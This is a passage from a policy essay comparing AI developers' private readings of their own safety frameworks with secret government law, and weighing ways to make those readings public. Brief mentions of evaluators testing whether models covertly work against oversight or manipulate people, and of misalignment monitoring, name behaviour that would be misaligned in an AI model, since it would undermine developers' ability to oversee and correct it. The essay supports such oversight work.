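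Legal scholars do not appear to have applied this debate to AI developers, and only part of it carries over. Judges defer to agencies because they presume Congress wanted the agency to fill the gaps. SB 53 lets a company write its own framework, but nothing in the act suggests the company should also have final say over the framework's meaning. Manning's concern applies to a developer at least as well as to an agency, since an agency usually has to invite public comment before it writes a rule and a company doesn't. Even if a judge extended the *Kisor* test to companies, OpenAI's reading of the misalignment clause would have trouble meeting it, because OpenAI published that reading on the day it released the model whose compliance depended on it.

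## How far does the comparison with secret law hold?

A court that rejected OpenAI's reading of its misalignment clause would be correcting a mistake about what the clause means. Critics of secret law object instead that people cannot find out what rule the government is following, and this objection applies even when the secret reading is legally sound.

### What is wrong with a secret rule

In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964) invented a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. At one point Rex writes a code and keeps it secret. Later he publishes a code but decides cases as if it did not exist. Fuller's answers to these two failures are promulgation (making laws public) and congruence (officials acting in line with the rules they have declared).

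Fuller knew that most people never read statutes, but he thought publication worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred looked up the law, because that person could criticize it. Fuller added, in a passage Goitein quotes, that if laws are not readily available, nothing stops officials from disregarding them. Congruence therefore depends on promulgation, because the public cannot tell when officials depart from a rule it cannot read.

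In a later passage of the book, quoted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2021), Fuller argued that a government should respect the expectations it creates by how it handles matters its announced rules don't settle, as well as the rules themselves. An elastic term leaves such matters open. If officials have applied a vague word in one way for years, people may reasonably rely on that, even though the text would allow another reading.

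The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009) that the objection to secret law is older and broader than democracy. He traced it from Plato through Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, neither of whom was a democrat. This matters for the comparison because a company has no voters. If secret law were wrong only because voters can't judge what they can't see, the objection would be hard to apply to a company.

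Goitein describes more practical harms. Officials have less reason to obey a law when they know that the public cannot hold them to it, which she calls a moral hazard. The law also gets worse, because outside experts can't point out errors and courts or legislators may never get a chance to correct them. John Yoo's first opinion on Stellar Wind had faults of this kind.

Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, argued in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015) that the Constitution is more hostile to secret law than to secret facts. He would not necessarily abolish secret law, but he wants public law to prevail over it. In *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government*, he specified that secret legal opinions should defer to public laws "as understood by the public". Under that principle, the government could not have defended its reading of "relevant"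 by pointing to a technical sense that only lawyers knew.

Secrecy also has defenders. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, considers four of their arguments: publishing a rule might expose a secret program, help people evade it, discourage frank advice inside government, or lead the public to foolishly reject a law that is good for them.

Manes, who taught law at the University at Buffalo, found that these arguments justify much less secrecy than governments claim. A general interpretation rarely reveals how a program operates. For example, the government refused to release its rules for handling Americans' intercepted messages before the Snowden leaks, but afterward published them with some passages blacked out. Nearly every police force publishes its rules on using force, although a criminal could try to exploit them. The government has also seldom lost much because of the public's supposed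 foolishness, since Congress often approved secret programs after they were exposed, including much of the Bush-era warrantless surveillance.

Companies can make similar arguments, and similar replies apply. Anthropic, for example, redacted forecasts of its research pace to avoid helping competitors. That reason can justify hiding the forecasts, but it's hard to see how it could justify hiding what the word "acceleration" means.

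### Four tests

Manes proposes judging a secret law by five characteristics: how much it affects the public, how far it departs from what a reader of the public law would expect, how much detail the government has disclosed, how long the secrecy will last, and how many people in government know. He designed these for government rules. Four simpler questions, which draw on all these writers, make it easier to compare governments with companies:

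1. Could the people affected know the reading?
2. Did the interpreter gain from it?
3. Could anyone contest it?
4. Did practice drift from the public text?

Manes's list doesn't include whether the interpreter benefits from a loose reading, but that factor belongs here because an interpreter who benefits needs more outside checking.

Two of Manes's examples, both of which extend old words to new technology, show that drift is a matter of degree. One federal statute lets the FBI demand "toll billing records" without a court order. Few readers would be surprised if the FBI secretly decided that this covered cellphones as well as landlines. The same statute covers "electronic communication transactional records", which Congress did not define. The FBI secretly took that phrase to include data that can show where a cellphone is. That reading would surprise an ordinary reader, and the public found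 out about it only because a court refused to let the bureau hide it.

| Test | Phone records | Stellar Wind | GPT-5.3-Codex | Anthropic's research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could those affected know? | No, until the 2013 leak | No, until press reports in 2005, and the first opinion stayed mostly hidden until 2018 | Yes from release day, but not during earlier internal use | Mostly, though the survey's 50 percent line emerged three months late |
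| Did the interpreter gain? | The government did; the judges had no obvious stake | Yes, Yoo was advising the president who wanted the program | Yes, OpenAI avoided having to show that its safeguards were sufficient | Sometimes, but in November Anthropic chose the stricter reading |
| Could anyone contest it? | Phone companies could, but none did | A few insiders, from 2003 | Yes, a watchdog did within five days, without changing the reading | Yes, but Anthropic decides and has redacted key evidence |
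| Did practice drift from the text? | Greatly | Greatly | Somewhat, by adding a condition | Little after each published revision, more in the staff survey |

The AI cases look most like the surveillance cases in who did the interpreting. OpenAI and Anthropic each had a stake in how its own commitments were interpreted, and each had the final say. OpenAI was arguably less impartial than the FISC, whose judges gained nothing by approving the phone records program. The cases differ most in how long it took outsiders to learn of an interpretation.

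That difference is partly due to how the readings became public. Leaks and lawsuits exposed the surveillance readings against the government's wishes, while the companies published the AI readings themselves or gave them to a reviewer who did. A reading that a company kept secret would do much worse on the first test, but it could not appear in the table. The table therefore shows that two developers have disclosed some of their interpretations, but not how many others they have withheld.

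Some lawyers argue that even the phone records program was not secret law. Donesa (2014), in *Is "Secret Law" Really Either?*, stressed that parts of all three branches of government had known about the reading of Section 215 and ratified it. Manes, like Goitein, would still call it secret because the public could not read it. But he treats a widely shared secret as less serious than one kept by a few officials, because more people can object to it. By that standard, a reading that 200 Anthropic employees and an outside evaluator have seen is among the less serious secrets.

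Anthropic stated in a share filing that it had met its research threshold. The statement was easy to miss but not secret, since anyone could have read it.

### Can a company have secret law at all?

Only Congress could amend Section 215, so when the government and the FISC secretly stretched the word "relevant", they made a decision that belonged to the legislature. This part of the complaint against secret law does not apply to an AI developer that reinterprets its own safety framework, because the developer wrote the framework and can change it whenever it likes.

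However, presidents also write rules for themselves, in executive orders. Yoo argued that a president could depart from a published order without telling anyone. Goitein counts such unannounced changes as secret law, even though nobody denies that the president may change the order. A safety framework is therefore more like an executive order than like a statute.

A developer's secret interpretation is also harder to excuse because the developer can amend its own commitments. The officials behind the phone records program would have had to persuade Congress to change Section 215, and might have failed. OpenAI could amend its framework without anyone's permission and risked little more than criticism by doing so, and avoiding criticism is not a good reason to leave the public with a misleading text.

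A more serious problem for the comparison is that AI developers lack the state's power to coerce people. In *The Rule of Law and Equality*, Gowder ties the rule of law to that power, arguing that officials should use it only under good faith and reasonable interpretations of existing rules, and that the people subject to the rules must be able to learn them. A developer can't search anyone's phone records or put anyone on a no-fly list. Someone who dislikes a developer's policies can use a different product, but people who objected to the phone records program would have had no practical way to avoid it, even if they had known about it.

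The usual reply is that the public bears the risk. If a model helps someone spread a disease, most of the victims will never have been the developer's customers, and they can't protect themselves by switching to a competitor. Manes makes a related point about government rules addressed only to officials. The rules for choosing drone-strike targets and the rules for maintaining the drones are both internal, but people care far more about secrecy in the targeting rules because they determine who may be killed. Like the targeting rules, a safety framework is addressed to insiders but mainly affects outsiders.

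This reply shows why outsiders have a strong interest in how a company reads its framework, but that interest does not make the reading law. Chemical manufacturers also expose strangers to danger, and if one of them secretly reinterpreted a safety promise, most people would call that deception or negligence. The same terms seem right for secretly reinterpreting a voluntary AI framework. The government directed its surveillance powers at people who had no say, while a developer that reads its framework loosely exposes people to a risk of harm. That harm could be far worse than a loss of privacy, but the wrong is of a different kind.

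The comparison is stronger for a document that a company has designated as its framework under California's SB 53 than for one it calls voluntary, because the statute requires the company to follow its framework. The company's text then sets its legal duty. If its officers privately decide that "significantly" means a fivefold improvement, nobody else can tell what the law requires of that company until a judge rules. That is close to secret law, although the attorney general can challenge the reading if he learns of it.

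The companies may be worse than the government in one respect, because they may keep fewer records of their readings. Deeks (2020) found that legal reasoning that never leaves the executive branch still has readers, including the officials who carry out a policy and later administrations. Snowden leaked documents that recorded such reasoning, and the ACLU sued for them. If a company officer settles the meaning of a word in conversation, there is no document to leak or subpoena.

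An AI company may not even have a settled reading to hide. Manes discusses an argument by another law professor, Jonathan Hafetz, that secret law is often really a problem of vague standards, which give officials so much discretion that no detailed rule exists to disclose. The same could easily be true of some AI frameworks. If a company called one model's help "significant" and a similar model's help insignificant, without ever deciding what the word meant, it would have no rule at all, but the published word would give the public the false impression that it did.

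### The government's own unpublished framework

The government's rules for reviewing AI models are a closer match for secret law. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the NSA to write a framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reported that this replaced an earlier plan for a mandatory 90-day review.

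The administration finished the framework by August 1 and previewed it with selected companies but did not publish it. According to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, the companies with access to the details included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Smaller developers and those that release their models openly mostly had to guess what the government would look for.

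Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that more than two dozen groups had asked the White House to publish the framework. They included Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left, which rarely agree about technology policy. The groups argued that secrecy would strengthen the biggest companies, because only they could prepare for the review.

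By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued, on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explained that the group had asked in August for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of the framework as a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

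On October 30 the government refused to release anything, despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarized the government's list of what it was withholding:

| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
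|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal advice |
| Draft executive order, May 24, with discussion of legal authority involving OLC | 7 pages | Internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" who could use a model before release | 46 pages | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |

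As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether these grounds were valid. The claim to protect internal advice looks doubtful for the framework itself. The government had finished the document and shown at least its contents to outside companies, so it was no longer just something for officials to consider. Judge Engelmayer rejected a similar claim over the boat strike memo because the government had treated that memo as working law. Courts usually defer more to the separate national security claim.

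Manes defines law by whether officials treat a general rule as binding on their own conduct. By that definition, the seven-page framework is law if officials must follow it when they decide which models to review and for how long, and just a plan if they may ignore it. The word "voluntary" doesn't settle the question, because it describes only the companies' side of the arrangement: they may be free to refuse a review.

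On the four tests it does poorly so far.

- **Knowledge.** The largest developers know what it contains, but their smaller rivals and the public don't. The phone companies were in a similar position, since they received the FISC's orders while their customers had no idea.
- **Gain.** The government gets an early look at powerful models, which Semafor suggested could help it with both cyberattacks and defense.
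- **Contest.** A company that has seen the framework can complain privately, though it may not want to annoy the officials reviewing its next model. Everyone else depends on the lawsuit.
- **Drift.** The executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Without the framework, outsiders can't check whether the reviews have become one in practice.

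There is some reason to suspect that they have. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days while officials were still writing the framework. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks. About 100 organizations had early access to models, and the government had published no criteria for choosing those organizations. A company that watched this might reasonably doubt that it could refuse a review without consequences.

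An important difference from the surveillance readings is that the public knows the AI framework exists and that the government is hiding it. Section 215 misled people because anyone who looked it up found an apparently complete rule. Nobody has a false text like that to rely on with the framework. Legislators can also demand the document by name, which they could not do with an interpretation whose existence was classified.

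Semafor's commentary offers a less worrying explanation, that the government isn't hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe and the review mainly gives officials advance notice of what is coming. The framework's seven-page length fits that account fairly well, but a short document with little in it would also be easy to publish.

The government's better argument is that attackers could learn what the reviewers check and work around it. De Mooy answers with the example of export controls. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as encryption key length, above which a product needs its attention, but has kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise say which abilities lead to a review, how long the review may last and how a company can appeal, without releasing the tests.

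Until they do, a developer can tell customers that its model has been through a government security review, and the customers cannot find out what the review involved. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". A company's private reading of its own framework may then come with an official endorsement based on a standard that is also kept from the public.

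## How could developers' interpretations be disclosed?

No American or European law clearly requires an AI developer to announce a new interpretation of a rule whose wording hasn't changed. A company could do so voluntarily, or governments could require it. The main designs for disclosure differ in who would learn of an interpretation, how soon, and whether they address what a rule means or check only that the company followed it. A reviewer who accepts a company's own definition of "significantly" can find that it fully complied, even if that definition makes the rule require very little.

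### Putting readings in the change log

A company could most simply publish its interpretations where it already publishes amendments. Anthropic's log comes close. The July 2026 entry on the research threshold gives the question that prompted the change and Anthropic's reasons for its answer. The public learned of this interpretation because Anthropic changed the text at the same time. If the Responsible Scaling Officer had settled the question with a judgment call, the policy would not have required an entry.

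If a developer publishes its interpretation of a commitment, outsiders can dispute it. Cotra, for example, could check METR's public findings against the clarified threshold without having seen the unredacted report.

A log entry can also have too little detail to be useful. In May 2026 Anthropic explained that it had revised its threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from that phrase whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach. The entry would have been more useful with an example of an AI model that the old and new wording treat differently.

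Members of Congress have proposed similar duties for OLC. A 2008 bill by Senator Russ Feingold would have required the attorney general to notify Congress when the Justice Department concluded that a statute did not bind the executive branch. In 2022 Senators Tammy Duckworth and Patrick Leahy proposed a bill requiring the department to publish OLC's opinions, with limited exceptions. Neither bill became law.

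The 2008 bill is the better model for AI companies because it covers only opinions that free the government from a public rule. A similar duty for developers would cover any interpretation that lets a company skip a safeguard that its published commitments, read in their ordinary sense, seem to require. Larkfield, the invented company, would have to disclose the memo in which it concluded that raising novices' success rate from 30% to 40% is not "significant" help, but it would not have to disclose a conclusion that a rise to 75% is significant. The 2022 bill depends on there being a formal opinion to publish, but a company officer may never write one.

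### Telling a regulator first

A company that doesn't want to publish its interpretations might agree to share them with a regulator in confidence. Large developers already send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The state could require these summaries to include any new interpretation of a company's safety framework.

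Because the summaries normally arrive every three months, a company could adopt an interpretation the day after sending a summary, release a model under it, and report the interpretation long after the release. To prevent this, the company would have to disclose an interpretation before relying on it.

Even so, such notices would fill a gap. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If the emergency office passed the notices on, the attorney general would at least know which readings to question. But the public would learn nothing new, much as in 2011, when Senator Wyden knew how the government interpreted "relevant" but could not tell the public.

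With an advance ruling, the regulator also has to answer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long offered something similar through its no-action letters. A company writes to the SEC's staff, explaining what it plans to do and why it thinks the plan is lawful. If the staff agree, they reply that they would not recommend enforcement action. The reply covers only the facts described and does not bind the courts or the commissioners. The SEC publishes both letters, although the company can ask for a delay of up to 120 days. Other companies read them to learn how the staff interpret a rule.

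AI developers would have a reason to put doubtful readings in writing under such a system, because a no-action letter would give them some protection. Officials ask for OLC opinions partly for the same reason, though those opinions protect them more. Unlike an OLC opinion, a no-action letter would come from an office outside the organization that wants to act. Its reliability would still depend on the facts supplied. John Yoo's opinions failed partly because he misdescribed what the NSA was doing, and a regulator who had never seen a model's test results could be misled in the same way.

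Advance rulings also take a lot of staff time. California's 2018 privacy law originally let any business ask the attorney general how to comply with it. Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, objected that he would have to give unlimited legal advice to private companies at public expense. New York's new AI office seems better suited to try advance rulings, because it can write rules and will specialize in AI.

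### Reviews of compliance

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent party regularly check whether a company follows its framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risk.

The framework's meaning falls somewhere between the two. A reviewer has to decide what a commitment requires before checking whether the company met it. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that key commitments may be "subjective or open to interpretation", and they worry that reviews of very vague ones could become box-ticking exercises.

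Their most promising answer is what auditors call a control framework, a list of specific checks drawn from the general text. For Larkfield, one check might be that the biology filter is on before release if novices' success rises from 30 in 100 to 45 or more. Whoever writes that check has interpreted "significantly" and put the interpretation in writing. If Larkfield supplied the figure of 45, the reviewer is only testing whether the company followed its own memo, whereas if the reviewer chose it, an outsider has interpreted the rule.

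The public might still never see a developer's interpretation. Even in the most thorough version of the proposal, the company publishes a summary and shares the details privately with key stakeholders, such as government bodies. Larkfield could publish the word "compliant" without disclosing the figure of 45. Publishing the list of checks, without the results, would fix this with little downside.

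Reviewers could be required to flag every commitment that needs a clearer definition. They could also state when they cannot determine whether the company met a commitment. Publishing that finding beside the clause would warn readers that its meaning is unsettled.

The proposal recommends a review every 12 months for companies that want to do more than the minimum. It suggests pairing a big accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm, because in 2025 the accountants knew little about advanced AI and the evaluators had never done a compliance review. A yearly review might not find an interpretation until many months after the company began relying on it, so it works better as a backup than as a way to give timely notice.

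Anthropic's annual outside review checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not how it interprets its commitments. California's legislature voted for a broader scheme in August 2026. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reports that the bill, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would give independent verification organizations a formal role in checking claims about AI safety. Whether they examined developers' interpretations would depend on the standards they checked against.

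### A public list of judgment calls

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) starts from a different complaint, that companies make many decisions about values that look like technical methods and that nobody requires them to present these as decisions.

OpenAI's capability tests of Astra are one example. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, and OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. If a model completes 40 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 30, it scores 70 when refusals count as successes and 40 when they count as failures. That choice may determine whether a model reaches a threshold based on what it "can" do. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it, but Martino Lena points out that the system card doesn't identify it as a choice.

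Under the proposal, the EU's AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which companies have to make such judgments. At each step, a developer would record its decision and the principle behind it. The regulator would not prescribe the decisions, but it could compare companies and ask consistent outliers to explain theirs. Martino Lena wants to add the taxonomy to the next revision of the EU's code of practice, and argues that a first version could be built from public documents.

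This design deals with meaning more directly than a compliance review does. It also makes a developer answer questions that someone else chose, so the company can't avoid disclosure by deciding that a reading is too minor to mention. However, the code binds only the companies that sign it, and the list would have to include the right steps. An entry for "how refusals are counted" would have revealed the Astra choice, but few people would have thought in advance to add an entry for whether a cybersecurity safeguard depends on autonomy. A general question at each release about which clauses the company found ambiguous and how it resolved them would cover more of these unforeseen cases.

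### Outsiders who are already inside

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI followed with a pilot program in November. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR has six employees at Anthropic with company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

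OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

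| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | Meaning of the rules, or only compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external review of Risk Reports | Evidence, reasoning and redactions | Some meaning, if the reviewer raises it |
| Anthropic's annual review | Whether the company followed its main procedures | Only compliance |
| METR inside Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Some meaning, where METR compares its findings with a threshold |
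| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against oversight | Neither |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Neither |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Neither |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Scope and quality of internal alignment tests | Neither directly |

"Neither" is not a criticism of the work, since whether a model deceives its developer matters more than how the developer reads a clause. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months on that question, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent examining how well OpenAI's tests detect behavior such as manipulation. But none of the four was asked whether OpenAI's misalignment clause applies to models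 without long-range autonomy.

Anthropic's external reviews come closer to disclosure. Under the policy, reviewers assess the information, the reasoning, the redactions and any disagreements. Their assignment doesn't include whether the officer read the policy correctly, but METR has raised such questions anyway, including about the 50 percent line in the staff survey. For an earlier review, the evaluators received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An outsider who can ask how a developer interpreted a word, and expect an answer, has much of what a disclosure rule would provide.

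METR has also criticized how Anthropic worded a determination. Brinsa reports that METR suggested describing the speed-up in the August report as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. However, the reviews of the February and August reports each appeared about three months after the report itself.

Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees, including how they interpret OpenAI's commitments, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an OpenAI researcher tells an evaluator that the team never applies a certain clause to small models, and nobody wrote this down, the evaluator may have no other proof. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that a question exists.

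### A notice for the disputed clause

A useful disclosure could be short, whatever the channel. The draft below shows what OpenAI might have published about its misalignment clause before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI did not write it, and the dates are invented.

| Part | Draft notice |
|---|---|
| Text | Preparedness Framework, April 2025, High cybersecurity: "large-scale internal deployment" requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". |
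| Reading | We apply this requirement only to models that also have long-range autonomy. If tests are inconclusive, it applies only if the Safety Advisory Group finds that the model has this ability. |
| Reasons | The framework describes the risk as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model that needs constant direction is unlikely to defeat our controls. |
| Rejected alternative | The requirement applies to every model rated High in cybersecurity, and a lack of autonomy is one way to satisfy it. This fits the clause and Appendix C.2 more closely, but it is broader than we intended in 2025. |
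| Effect | We may use GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company without a Safeguards Report on misalignment. Under the alternative we would need one, and our current monitoring would not be adequate for it. |
| Date | Adopted and published January 12, 2026. Large-scale internal use under this reading begins January 26. We will amend the clause by April 12. |

The two-week gap before the reading takes effect is probably the most valuable part. The Midas Project objected within five days of the actual release, so two weeks would have given it time to object before the company acted. The deadline for amending the clause also matters, because OpenAI's actual promise to clarify the wording had no date.

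A company would find the "rejected alternative" and "effect" entries hardest to write because they require it to show what it gains from its reading and to address the strongest opposing argument. Yoo failed to do the latter when he left out the steel seizure case. Even with the notice, the reading could be wrong, and critics could still say so. California's attorney general could also still challenge it if the framework had legal force.

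### Objections

Trade secrets are a weak objection to a notice like this one, which contains no test questions, model designs or research plans. The objection is stronger when a reading includes a sensitive number. Anthropic's research threshold depends on the fastest progress it has seen without significant help from AI. If the company settled on an exact yearly rate, publishing it would show rivals how quickly its methods improve. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. In such a case, the company could publish how it calculates the baseline, withhold the figure and let an evaluator confirm that the figure had not changed since a stated date. Anthropic already has to disclose the existence of each redaction in a public Risk Report.

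Reviews raise more serious security concerns than notices because reviewers need access to internal files. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest recording which files reviewers open, limiting each reviewer's access to what the job requires, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room. A published notice doesn't carry these risks, but it could help an attacker if the interpretation reveals how to stay below a limit.

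A company might also answer a vague rule with a vague notice, such as "significant help means help that is material in context". Its lawyers would have reason to prefer this, because a frank notice could become evidence against the company. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review showing that a company knew of a danger and did not respond could help prove negligence. A regulator could counter this by requiring examples of what does and doesn't meet the definition. Larkfield would then have to name one test result that counts as significant help and one that doesn't.

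Another remedy is to demand more detailed frameworks, which leave less to interpret. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The choice is difficult because the law deliberately trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices. A very detailed framework would also need frequent amendment. As a reasonable middle course, Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with conditions. For example, a company would specify when it will consult outside experts instead of writing that it "may" do so.

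A rule that covers only documents would miss interpretations that nobody writes down. The duty to disclose should therefore apply to decisions. If Larkfield released the model that scored 40 and left off the filter, it would have to explain why 40 was not significant, whether or not a memo existed. Reviewers could also compare decisions. If a model that scored 40 was released without the filter and one that scored 41 was released with it, either someone set a cutoff between the two scores or nobody was applying a consistent rule. Interviews can also uncover unwritten habits, though employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or own stock in the company.

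The hardest objection to answer is that regulators and reviewers may come to share the company's view. They depend on the company for facts, and AI safety is a small field. Among the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California office that receives the confidential summaries. This doesn't show that any of them was biased, but it does show that companies, regulators and policy researchers hire from the same group. Commercial ties add to the problem. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Accenture is partnering with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude.

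Confidential notices and advance rulings are the most exposed to this danger, because only the company argues its case. The FISC approved the bulk collection of phone records in secret, after hearing only from the government. Regulators could reduce the danger by inviting outsiders to argue against the company's reading before the regulators answer it, and by publishing each notice or ruling, after a delay if necessary.
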